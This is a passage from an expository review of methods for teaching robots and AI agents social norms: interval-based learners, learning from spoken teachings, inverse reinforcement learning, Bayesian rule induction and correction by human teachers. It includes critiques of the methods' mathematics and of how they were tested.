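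Agent 1 always identified its location correctly. Agent 2 was certain of its location in the middle of each room but unsure at the threshold between them, where it counted each observation partly towards the library and partly towards the boardroom. The table gives some of the two agents' final intervals.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
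| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 1 estimated the norms for each room separately. For talking, its intervals centre on about 0.46 in the library and 0.81 in the boardroom, and they stayed at [0, 1] where it had no data. Agent 2 used some answers about the boardroom in its estimates for the library. Everybody allowed talking in the boardroom, which raised its estimate for talking in the library, where its interval of [0.57, 0.78] excludes the true figure of 42%. Its estimate for walking in the library is even further off, and its estimate for drinking there came from answers that concerned only the boardroom.

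Sarathy and colleagues present these errors as a success for the model, because it shows how two learners with different senses come to hold different norms. But they had made two conflicting predictions about Agent 2. They expected an agent that is unsure of its context to be less certain of the norms there, and they also expected its intervals to be narrower, because it would use the observations at the threshold twice. The second prediction was correct. For the actions that appeared in both rooms, Agent 2's intervals are about 0.22 wide and Agent 1's about 0.37, so the agent that misjudged where it was was also more confident. In a hospital, a robot with this fault would apply the norms of the corridor in a patient's room, and the width of its interval would not reveal the mistake.

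They suggest that agents could notice such differences by comparing intervals, and could count as agreeing if the intervals overlap or their centres are close. The overlap test would have missed the disagreement here, because the two intervals for talking in the library overlap from 0.57 to 0.64 even though one agent leans towards "not permitted" and the other towards "permitted". Comparing the centres, 0.46 and 0.68, would at least have shown a gap.

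### Whether the interval measures disagreement

Sarathy and colleagues write that the algorithm approaches the human averages but keeps some uncertainty, reflecting participants' imperfect agreement. They also write that the width represents the amount of evidence. They repeat both claims in the companion paper of the same year, where they ran the algorithm on thirty participants' answers about the library and the jogging path. Only the claim about the amount of evidence fits the mathematics.

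With fixed weights, the interval's width after n answers is p₁ⁿ, regardless of how the answers split. In Agent 1's results, everyone allowed reading in the library and 42% allowed talking, yet both intervals are 0.37 wide. Across the ten norms on which Agent 1 had data, consensus ranged from 32% to 100%, but the width stayed between 0.36 and 0.38.

The whole interval can be calculated from the share of people who said yes. The lower bound is 0.63 times that share, and the upper bound is 0.37 above the lower one. For talking in the library this gives [0.26, 0.63], against the published [0.27, 0.64]. The same calculation reproduces all ten of Agent 1's intervals to within 0.02. Agent 1's intervals were therefore bound to contain the human averages. A learner that weights its answers about equally would get the same result with any data, so this result is not evidence that the method suits norms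 in particular.

A simple Bayesian model behaves as the two papers claim theirs do. Suppose thirty people answer and the prior is flat. If all thirty say yes, the share of the community that would say yes lies between about 0.89 and 1.00 with 95% probability. If thirteen say yes, the range is about 0.27 to 0.61, which is three times as wide. The range narrows when people agree, and it would also narrow if more people answered. Dempster-Shafer theory allows this behaviour, but the averaging rule that Sarathy and colleagues chose prevents it.

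Oddly, the rule also shrinks the width when answers are reused. In the companion paper, Sarathy and colleagues also ran the algorithm over the same answers several times in random order. By their equations, a second pass with the same weights would shrink a width of 0.37 to 0.14.

The centre of the interval also estimates only how many people endorse a norm, not how strongly they demand it. Nearly everyone would presumably say that a library visitor should push the chair back under the table and should leave when the fire alarm sounds. The algorithm would learn nearly the same interval for both norms, although people expect the first and absolutely require the second. A robot that had to choose between tidying chairs and clearing the exit would need to know how strongly people demand each, which yes or no answers do not show. These answers also leave out prevalence, so the interval does not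 directly measure either condition in the group's definition.

### Learning from what people say

People usually teach norms in sentences, such as "You should not eat on the bus". *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a Northwestern University system that learns norms from such sentences. It parses each sentence and fills slots for the context, the behaviour, the evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and the prevalence (from "continuously" down to "never"). Olson and Forbus also call the result a norm frame, but theirs describes a single norm rather than a group of norms.

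The system can store both that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes steal, because it has separate slots for evaluation and prevalence. A single interval per norm can't hold both facts. The system still doesn't distinguish between stronger and weaker demands, since it translates "should", "ought to" and "must" all as obligatory.

Each sentence puts a mass of 0.9 on its own value and 0.1 on the whole set of values, because the system never trusts a speaker completely. To combine two sentences, Olson and Forbus use the rule that Dempster proposed, in place of the weighted average:

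m₁₂(c) = Σ m₁(a) · m₂(b) / (1 − K), summed over all a and b with a ∩ b = c

The rule multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the answers shared by the two masses' sets. Where the sets share no answers, the sources contradict each other. The rule sums these conflicting products as K, discards them, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.

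In their example, a bus driver says that one may eat on the bus, two friends say that one should not, a stranger says that one should, and a sign says that one can. The resulting interval is [0.47, 0.48] for both "optional" and "impermissible", while "obligatory" gets about 0.04. The intervals are extremely narrow although the sources contradict one another. Under Dempster's rule, five sources that agreed would have produced an even narrower interval, but the difference between widths of 0.01 and 0.00001 is too small for a robot to use in practice. The conflict shows up more clearly in the nearly equal support for two incompatible answers.

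The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that state a norm and 135 that don't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers wrote some of the sentences themselves and simplified others, and the questions were about sentences the system had just read. The results are therefore good evidence that it parses and stores simple statements correctly, but little evidence of how well it would handle ordinary conversation.

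### Conditions for combining testimony

Speakers don't always say what they believe. Olson's 2025 thesis gives the example of a visitor to an island whose people, the Flarps, have unfamiliar customs. The visitor wants to know what the Flarps as a group believe. In the library, a friend, Karli, whispers that one doesn't have to wear shoes in public. Later a barista, Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor has reason to trust Karli more than Demarcus.

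The example supports a stronger argument against Bayesian methods than the one from 2017. To apply Bayes' rule, the visitor would need the probability that a Flarp believes shoes are obligatory, and the probability that someone who believes this would say so. Olson argues that nobody can observe such frequencies, because beliefs are hidden. A uniform prior would be an assumption about them. Ordinary probability also implies that if there is a one-in-three chance that Demarcus believes shoes are obligatory, there is a two-in-three chance that he doesn't, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory can leave the remaining two thirds uncommitted.

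The visitor can estimate whether a speaker is being honest. Olson proposes a rule for this called "As Reliable as Me", in which hearers ask how often they would state their true views in the speaker's situation. Most people would speak freely to a friend in a library and less freely in front of an angry boss. Olson admits that the rule causes a cold-start problem for machines. A robot has no experience of such situations, so the programmer has to supply the reliabilities. The method then depends on an unjustified reliability instead of an unjustified prior, and it is not obvious that the reliability is easier to justify.

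Olson then sets out conditions that any method of combining testimony should meet:

- Agreement between speakers should strengthen a conclusion.
- The order in which the learner combines statements should make no difference.
- The way the learner groups the statements should make no difference either.
- Counting the same statement twice should add nothing.
- No speaker's statement should wipe out another's.
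- The learner should never conclude that a group holds two incompatible norms.

The 2017 averaging algorithm violates several of these conditions. Its result depends on the order of the answers, and a repeated answer narrows its interval. Dempster's rule satisfies the conditions on agreement, order and grouping. Olson adds a record of which statements the system has already combined, so that it doesn't count any twice.

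Dempster's rule also lets a completely certain source cancel any source that contradicts it. To prevent this, Olson leaves some doubt about each speaker, by default 0.1. This also answers an objection that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised against the theory in the 1980s. If one source gives 0.99 to "obligatory" and 0.01 to "optional", and another gives 0.99 to "impermissible" and 0.01 to "optional", they overlap only on "optional". Dempster's rule then makes "optional" certain, although each source gave it almost no support. With a doubt of 0.1 about each source, the rule gives about 0.47 each to "obligatory" and "impermissible" and only 0.01 to "optional".

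For the Flarps, suppose that Karli's reliability is 0.9 and that of Demarcus 0.3. Karli's statement doesn't settle whether shoes are optional or impermissible, so her mass goes to the pair {optional, impermissible}. Multiplying the masses gives:

- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for "optional or impermissible"
- 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for "obligatory"
- 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for no conclusion
- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for contradiction

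Dividing the first three by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 gives 0.863, 0.041 and 0.096, so the interval for "one need not wear shoes" is [0.863, 0.959]. Olson counts a norm as believed if the centre of its interval is at least 0.9, but calls this threshold arbitrary. The centre here is 0.911, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps don't require shoes. But if Karli's reliability were 0.85, the centre would be 0.87, and the visitor would draw no conclusion.

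Any threshold above 0.5 satisfies the condition on incompatible norms. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the opposite, so when the centre of the interval between belief and plausibility is above 0.5, the belief in a norm exceeds the belief in its opposite. The opposite of "obligatory" includes "impermissible", so if "obligatory" passes, the belief in "impermissible" must be smaller, and the two can't both pass.

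A more serious difficulty is that Dempster's rule and the averaging algorithm estimate different things. Suppose ten Flarps each have a reliability of 0.9, and six say that shoes are obligatory while four say that they are optional. The rule yields a belief of 0.99 that the Flarps consider shoes obligatory, whereas the averaging algorithm would end up near 0.6 after enough such answers. Olson's version treats one member's belief as the group's belief, so it assumes that the group holds a single view and treats the minority as probable error. That is reasonable if the Flarps share one view and some of them misstate it. If they really disagree, the robot will report a near-consensus that doesn't exist. The condition that no speaker should wipe out another still holds formally, because the four dissenters' view keeps a belief of 0.01.

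Ignoring the order of statements can also make a robot slow to adapt when norms change. If a hospital ward begins to require masks, statements from last year count as much as those from this week, so the old majority may take a long time to overturn. The averaging algorithm would adapt faster because it favours recent answers. Olson suggests counting only each person's latest statement, which would also stop one talkative person from having too much influence, but leaves this to future work.

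### A test with reversed teachings

Olson programmed the method into Companion, the software that Olson and Forbus had used, and tested it on 109 actions from psychological studies of moral judgment: 34 moral violations such as hitting someone, and 75 breaches of convention such as eating with one's fingers. After receiving statements of the ordinary norms, the system classified all 109 correctly. This was an easy test of how it combines evidence, because every statement had a reliability of 0.9. A single statement therefore produces the interval [0.9, 1.0], whose centre of 0.95 already exceeds the threshold.

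The system will therefore adopt almost anything that one person tells it, as the second half of the test showed. Olson reversed every teaching, so that hitting people became obligatory, and the system accepted all 34 reversed moral norms. Olson then added seven fixed moral principles, such as a prohibition on harm and an obligation to help, which override what the system learns from people. With these in place, the system rejected 28 of the 34 and still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. The one it did not learn concerned talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

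The principles protected the system against all 27 reversed prohibitions but only one of the seven reversed obligations. From "do not harm anyone" the system can infer "do not hit anyone", because hitting is a kind of harming. It can't infer "help this injured person" from "help people", because a person can obey the general rule by helping in many other ways. The principles would therefore not have stopped someone from teaching it to leave the injured alone.

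## Telling norms apart from habits and wishes in observed behaviour

Collecting judgments takes time, and nobody will run a survey for every room a robot enters. Watching people takes less effort, since a hospital robot passes hundreds of people a day who are following the ward's norms. However, Malle and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that observation alone will not give an agent norm competence.

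### What a silent observer misses

Their argument applies to a learner whose only evidence is a record of who did what, where and when. Such a record contains little evidence of prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could see. In a year at a library's front desk, a robot may never see a visitor burn a book or read while standing on one leg. Its record would then contain neither act, although the library forbids only the first.

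Norms produce visible behaviour, but so do wishes and habits. On a warm day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue to buy it. Only the queueing follows a norm, but a robot cannot tell this by counting how many people do each. A norm may also apply only to people in certain roles. Pupils raise a hand before they speak and stay in their seats, while the teacher talks freely and walks about. A robot that learns a single set of rules for the classroom will conclude that the teacher keeps breaking them.

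These premises hold for a learner that only counts acts, but they may not hold for one that also knows what people want or who holds which role. Malle and colleagues list further evidence that an observer could use. People who follow a norm tend to act alike, so customers wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways. An act that puts the agent at a disadvantage also suggests a norm, since everybody in the queue would rather order at once. So does an act that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door. The clearest sign is disapproval, as when a customer scolds a queue-jumper, and the sharpness of the scolding indicates the strength of the norm's normative demand.

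However, this evidence is patchy. People rarely praise mere compliance, so approval seldom shows that a norm requires the act. They express disapproval only after a violation, and least often in communities where almost everybody complies, which is where one would most like to train a robot. Judging what a person gave up by acting requires knowing what they wanted and what else they could have done, and Malle and colleagues wrote that no algorithm of the time could use this information. They recommended that designers install a starting set of norms, which the robot then updates by watching people, noticing disapproval and asking for advice.

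### Inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known way for a machine to learn from observed behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from rewards. It starts with demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions from someone performing a task) and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour a good choice. The robot can then use that function to plan in situations nobody demonstrated.

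Suppose the nurse assistant watches human nurses deliver medicine. It knows the points from the first section, 6 for walking straight in and 5 for stopping to announce oneself, but not the penalty x for entering unannounced. If all the nurses stop to announce themselves, x must be greater than 1. But penalties of 1.5 and 100 explain their behaviour equally well, so perfect compliance sets only a lower limit on the penalty.

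Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version, narrows this down by assuming that people choose courses of action with higher total rewards more often, but not always. The probability of each course is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. With a penalty of 3, the model predicts that nurses announce themselves in e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) = 88% of deliveries, and the learner can estimate the penalty from how often they forget. The learner still cannot tell from this estimate whether the ward insists on the announcement or the nurses just like to greet their patients.

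Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that the method also copies bad examples. In their simulated shop, an agent can steal a trinket or buy it for 30 dollars. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, so buying it yields 30, and getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. If the agent keeps the trinket even when caught, stealing yields 60 − 100p on average, where p is the probability of getting caught, so stealing yields more than buying whenever p is below 0.3. An agent that infers rewards by watching the thief will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method of learning from observation has this problem.

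They also prove that some norms cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the current step. Adapted to a hospital, their example has a corridor between a kitchen and a ward. One norm requires a robot leaving the kitchen to go through the corridor into the ward. Another requires a robot leaving the ward to enter the corridor and not turn back. The right direction in the corridor therefore depends on which room the robot just left. But for any reward function R(s, a, s′), there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and a robot that always makes the same choice in the corridor breaks one of the norms.

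Arnold and colleagues put the robot's failure rate at 50%, which is too low for their own example. A robot that always turns towards the ward is right once and then wrong on every later visit to the corridor, and one that always turns towards the kitchen is wrong every time. Only a robot that chooses by coin toss gets the rate down to 50%. As described earlier, the remedy is to add the relevant history to the state, in this case the place the robot came from. Arnold and colleagues accept this, but note that inverse reinforcement learning does not discover which history matters. A robot that stored its entire history would never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalise.

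Arnold and colleagues add that an agent that has learned only rewards "might know what to do, but not why to do it". Such an agent also can't detect a conflict between norms. Suppose the learned rewards subtract 3 points for entering unannounced and 4 for waking a sleeping patient. A robot bringing medicine to a sleeping patient will enter unannounced, because announcing itself would wake the patient and lose more points. Nothing in the calculation marks the two penalties as norms or records that the robot broke one to keep the other, so the robot could not tell the nurse about the conflict.

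This objection applies fully to a reward function that gives one opaque number per step, but less to one that sums named penalties, such as "unannounced entry". An engineer can read those penalties, and a program could report when every option incurs one. Even then, the robot would lack information about whether a penalty reflects a norm.

Several researchers have tried to recover more than a reward from behaviour. None of the four studies below used a physical robot.

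### Shared norms and private wishes

A wish belongs to one person, whereas a norm applies to everyone in the setting. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people use this difference to tell the two apart. In the fullest version of their model, an observer who sees a person act revises the probability of a norm as follows:

P(N | A) ∝ P(N) · Σ_D P(A | D, N) · P(D | N)

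N is whether the norm exists, A is what the person did, and D is whether they wanted to do it. The sum is over both values of D, so the observer needs to know how common the wish is but not whether this person has it. Each additional person adds a factor with their own D, while N is the same for everyone.

Tan and Ong introduce the idea with a visitor to a foreign cafeteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the visitor thinks there is a 50% chance that returning trays is a norm there. He expects 80% of diners to return their trays if the norm exists, and 20% if it doesn't, because some people like to tidy up. When one diner returns a tray, the probability of the norm rises to 80%. When another leaves a tray behind, it falls back to 50%. A third person then scolds the one who left the tray. If scolding is ten times as likely where the norm exists, the probability rises to 91%.

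The same reasoning applies to the ice cream. Suppose that 80% of people on the beach would eat one anyway, and that a norm would raise the figure to 95%. Each person who eats an ice cream is weak evidence for the norm, while each person who doesn't is fairly strong evidence against it. If eight people out of ten eat one, an observer who first thought the norm had a 50% chance of existing should lower that to about 20%. The method therefore answers the objection about wishes if the observer knows roughly how many people would do the thing without a norm.

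To find out whether people reason this way, Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and showed them two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant, and Casey, who saw it, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Most participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely Bailey is to return the tray if there is a norm but Bailey doesn't want to. About 50 participants per story judged how likely the norm and the characters' wishes were after seeing what the characters did. Tan and Ong then correlated these judgments with the predictions of five models.

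| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both wishes and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not wishes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing wishes | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wishes only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the model in the first row. Participants thought a norm would make people want to return their trays more, and would also make them likelier to do so regardless of what they wanted. But in the tray story this model fits no better than one that leaves norms out. The case that observers need the concept of a norm therefore rests on the littering story, where the norm conflicts with what Avery wants. The correlations are also based on only a few average judgments per story.

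Tan and Ong note that many participants were sure of the norm before anyone acted, which made it hard to detect whether seeing people comply made them more confident in it. They suggest repeating the experiment in an alien setting where participants have no expectations. They also gave participants the norm to judge ("People should return their trays after eating"), whereas a robot in an unfamiliar cafeteria would have to think of it first.

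### Inferring rules in a simulated orchard

In a later study, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), the learner chooses among many candidate norms. The study uses a Markov game, an MDP with several agents that each have their own rewards. The agents live in a simulated orchard and earn rewards by eating apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The agents' appearance shows their roles, such as cleaner or farmer.

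Each candidate norm is a rule. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result they must not have. For example, an agent may not move to a cell with apples in somebody else's territory. A prescription, which Oldenburg and Tan call an obligation, consists of a trigger, a required result and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Because a rule can apply only to a certain role, a learner can watch a farmer ignore the dirty river without concluding that the farmer is breaking a norm. This answers the objection about the teacher and the pupils, as long as the learner can see who has which role.

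The learner updates the probability of each rule ν whenever another agent takes an action a in a state s:

P(ν | s, a) ∝ P(ν) · π(a | s, ν), where π(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Q^ν(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s if ν is a norm and violations carry a penalty. In the earlier example of the nurses, if there is no norm, stopping to announce oneself scores 5 and walking in scores 6, so the formula predicts that 27% of nurses will stop. If there is a norm with a penalty of 3, it predicts 88%. Each nurse who stops multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. A learner that starts out giving the norm a 5% probability will give it 95% after seeing five nurses stop.

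The same calculation reveals some prohibitions even when everyone obeys them. An agent that takes a longer route to avoid a neighbour's apples would be behaving oddly if it were free to take them. The learner can infer this only because it knows how tempting the apples are. It therefore needs a good model of what the others want and how their world works, which is easier to supply for an orchard where everybody wants apples than for a hospital.

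Oldenburg and Tan tested a learner with 68 candidate rules. Three experienced agents were following five of them. The learner learned most of the five within 300 steps, while methods that learn from rewards without a model of the world had needed millions of steps. But it gave an average probability of 0.4 to the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such norm existed.

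The learner also adopted many norms that did not exist. By the end it had adopted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it adopted were real, or roughly four out of 13. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the adopted rules were real. One false rule prohibited moving while the river was more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and the learner never saw anyone move when it was. When nobody has had occasion to break a prohibition, observed behaviour looks the same whether or not the prohibition exists.

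The learner also inferred false rules because it updated each rule separately to save computation. If "clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty" explains what the cleaner does, a similar rule with a threshold of 40% should become less likely, but the learner tended to accept both.

Oldenburg and Tan built their learner on the assumption that the other agents share a set of norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. When three learners started without any norms and watched one another, this assumption led them to converge on common rules, many of which served no purpose. A robot built on the same assumption could mistake a ward's habits for norms and, by following them, encourage others to follow them too.

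### Learning rules in temporal logic

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a program that learns from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but produces a formula in linear temporal logic instead of a reward function. An example is "G quiet", where G means "always". People can read such formulas, and the formulas can express the order of events, which addresses two of the complaints about learned rewards.

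A good formula has to fit the demonstrations but not all behaviour, so "always true" is useless. Kasenberg and Scheutz measure a formula's violation cost as the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a demonstration to make the formula hold, with later steps counting for less. They therefore subtract the violation cost of an agent that acts at random, and lower scores are better. If a demonstrator is noisy in two steps out of ten and a random agent in five, then, ignoring the discount on later steps, "always quiet" scores 2 − 5 = −3 and "always true" scores 0. They also favour short formulas. They search by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of formulas and keeps the best ones.

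Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the program in two small simulations. In one, an agent follows the rule that a certain state should always be good, but its attempts to make the state good succeed only 1% of the time. When they scored formulas by the states that occurred, the program settled on a formula that no behaviour could satisfy in 18 of 20 runs. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent had chosen, the correct rule was among the best formulas in all 20 runs. Scoring by actions could help with norms that people try to keep but often can't, like the farmer's payment.

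In the other simulation, a vacuum-cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In all 20 runs, the program failed to recover this rule and instead found "the room is always clean" and "the room is eventually clean, again and again". Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the learned formulas arguably better, because they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour. The difference matters for learning norms, however, because the original rule prescribes an act, while the learned ones describe a goal that a robot could also reach by sweeping or by asking somebody else to clean. It is also impossible to tell from the formulas whether the demonstrator wants a clean room or has to provide one, so the method does not address the objection about wishes.

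The method also assumes that the learner knows how the environment works and that no other agents are present. Scoring by actions took about nine hours for the vacuum-cleaning task, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning might easily recover suitable rewards in both simulations, and probably faster. They suggest that a future learner could invent new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them, which might show whether the norm is "vacuum" or "make sure the room is clean". *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is about a related form of learning in which the learner asks questions.

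### Prescriptions from a simulated supermarket

In 2017, Arnold and colleagues proposed that a robot should store its norms explicitly and maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In 2025, Scheutz and Little built an agent that does this with norms it has learned from demonstrations, described in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*.

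If the demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as prescribed (the paper's word is "obligated"). If they take different actions there, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats every other action as prohibited unless it has evidence to the contrary. This lets the agent infer prohibitions, which are hard to observe because demonstrators don't take prohibited actions. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

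Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket on a grid of 437 squares. In the first task, the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had learned a single prescribed action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had to choose an action. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its own training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. In a separate test, an ordinary learner working through a whole shopping list violated norms more than 50 times per attempt early in training.

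The comparison leaves out the work needed to produce the demonstrations. They came from another software agent, which had practised 2,500 times and lost points for every norm violation, so the designers had to write out the norms before the agent could demonstrate them. Scheutz and Little also ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the task, which took about 50 hours. It recovered a large reward for reaching the baskets and a small penalty for each step, but nothing that represented a norm.

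The strict interpretation is safe only in a predictable world. Scheutz and Little assume that every action succeeds, and they acknowledge that an agent in a state nobody demonstrated will classify that state as forbidden and be unable to work out how to leave it. In the basket task, the agent's state also records only its own position, so a step that was harmless in the demonstrations could make it bump into a shopper who was not there before.

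For the full shopping trip, a second algorithm looks for more general norms. It finds the places that all the demonstrations pass through and records which facts change from one place to the next. It inferred from two trips with different shopping lists that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put food in it, pay and be at the exit. These norms, unlike the step-by-step prescriptions, could carry over to a supermarket with a different layout.

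Scheutz and Little admit that an action their agent infers to be required may simply be the best one, and the four norms it inferred illustrate the problem. One is to fetch a basket, but none of the twelve norms the simulation monitors, which include prohibitions on shoplifting and on bumping into other players, requires this. The demonstrators fetched a basket because doing so was part of their plan for the task. The inferred duty to pay is also slightly wrong, because the simulation prohibits only leaving with unpaid food. A customer who looks around and leaves without buying anything would break the learned rule.

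## Learning from instruction and correction

A shop assistant could correct the faulty payment rule in one sentence: "You only pay if you take something." Teaching a robot takes people more time than letting it watch them, but a teacher can explain what observed behaviour doesn't show, such as the reason for an act or a rule nobody has had occasion to break.

### What a teacher's remark adds

An instruction specifies an action for the robot to take, as when a nurse says, "Announce yourself before you go in." Evaluative feedback is a rating of something the robot did or proposed, such as "good", "bad" or a number. A correction replaces what the robot did with something better. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, write it as a change Δξ to a course of action ξ:

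ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ

The sign ≻ means "is better than". The corrected course has to be better than the original, but it need not be the best available.

Suppose the robot nurse assistant has four options at Ms. Jones' door: walk in, announce itself, wait, or take the medicine back to the front desk. If the nurse tells it to announce itself, it knows what to do. If it walks in and she says "bad", three options remain, and the robot may have to try them one by one. If she says "announce yourself instead", it learns that announcing itself is better than walking in, but not whether waiting would have been acceptable. Ratings can express degree more easily than instructions. The nurse can give −2 for interrupting an examination and −1 for speaking too softly, whereas an instruction conveys degree only if she uses a graded word such as "must".

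A rating also differs from the reward in reinforcement learning because it applies to the action the robot has just taken, while the effect of a reward for a finished delivery has to spread back, step by step, to the actions that led there. In the simulations in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), which assumed ideal teachers, evaluative feedback was so much more informative than a predefined reward function that adding the function made no visible difference. Adding instructions whose meaning the robot had to work out sped up learning by 80% in an object-sorting task.

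People also teach by describing, as in "patients here sleep after lunch". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats an instruction as information about the policy the teacher wants and a description as information about the reward function. In its model, instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy. That makes sense for the nurse assistant, since "announce yourself" is enough for one delivery, but a robot that works alone all night will meet situations the instruction does not cover. Ordinary remarks often combine the types, as in "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!", an example from *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021).

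### "No, not in here"

Suppose a robot brings medication into a patient's room, announces itself in its usual voice, and hears the nurse say, "No, not in here." Her remark fits all three of the mistakes about norms that Malle and colleagues (2020) say a robot can make.

- **Wrong context.** The robot has taken the room for the hallway, or it has not noticed that a doctor is examining the patient.
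- **Missing norm.** The robot knows where it is but has no norm for that place about, say, lowering its voice.
- **Wrong demand.** The robot knows that it should announce itself and that it should be quiet, but it has given the announcement too much weight.

Each mistake needs a different repair. If the robot misidentified the context, it should learn which features mark an examination and leave its norms unchanged. If it lacks a norm, it should add one, and if a demand is wrong, it should change the number. Suppose the demand is +0.7 for announcing itself and +0.5 for being quiet. If the robot reads the remark as a complaint about demand and lowers the first number to +0.4, it will walk in unannounced on every patient, including those getting dressed, although the nurse may have been thinking only of the examination. If it wrongly attributes the mistake to the context, it will make the same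 noise in the next room.

Malle and colleagues illustrate the three corrections with remarks that are easier to classify: "No, we aren't in the patient room", "Here, you also have to…" and "It's more important to…". A nurse in a hurry won't always be so clear. The robot could wait for more evidence, since a nurse who accepts the same announcement next door probably doesn't object to its demand. It could also ask whether she means this room or every room, which would take a few seconds and avoid the wrong repair.

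The 2020 list of three mistakes may be incomplete. Malle and Chi (2024), in *Norm learning, teaching, and change*, describe a person's representation of a norm by six properties, including context specificity, demand and prevalence, and examine which of them change. The 2020 list leaves out prevalence, which a correction such as "Nobody does that any more" would address.

### The starting norm base and the norm-learning game

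Malle and colleagues proposed a way to collect such corrections before the robot enters a ward. Designers first choose the community and the robot's role, and then identify the relevant norms with experiments like the listing and detection tasks described earlier. For a nurse assistant they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved. The result is a starting norm base, a table in which each filled cell assigns a demand to an action in a context:

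N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

Here C_i is one of the contexts, A_j is one of the robot's actions, and D_f gives the norm's type and demand. The table below shows a small part of such a base, with invented numbers.

| Context | Be quiet | Announce yourself | Ask the chief physician's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | +0.3 | | |
| Patient's room | +0.6 | | |
| Patient's room, delivering medication | +0.5 | +0.7 | |
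| Store room, picking up pain medication | | | +0.9 |

Malle and colleagues would begin with about a dozen broad contexts and add variants later, such as a patient's room with a visitor or a doctor present. With twelve contexts and a repertoire of 50 actions, the table of norms would have 600 cells, and ten norms per context would fill 120 of them. If a cell is empty, the robot treats that action as irrelevant in that context. This saves a great deal of computation, but a cell may also be empty because nobody thought of the norm. Such gaps are more likely for prohibitions, because people list fewer of them.

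The norm-learning game is meant to find these gaps. A teacher from the community describes a starting context and a task to the robot, the robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher comments on the plan. The robot doesn't carry out the plan, so it can propose something forbidden and the teacher can object without risk to anyone. The game can therefore teach prohibitions that a robot would miss by only watching people, but only if one of its proposed plans violates them. For example, if the robot never proposes wheeling a sleeping patient out of the way, the game won't teach it that this is forbidden.

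In the first version of the game, teachers choose from fixed types of feedback. They can introduce a new variant of a context, add a norm to a context, or change a norm's demand. They pick new norms from the robot's existing list of actions. Because teachers classify their own feedback, the robot doesn't have to interpret ambiguous corrections such as "No, not in here." Malle and colleagues left for later a harder version in which the robot interprets free speech and learns new actions.

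A choice from the menu can still be too vague. If the robot gives +0.5 to entering through an open door and +0.4 to announcing itself, and the teacher says the announcement matters more, +0.6 and +1.0 would both fit her correction. Malle and colleagues suggest that teachers could be more precise by using words from the graded vocabulary, such as "expected" or "required". They also want the robot to compare the answers of all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification, which might lead people to notice contradictions in their own norms.

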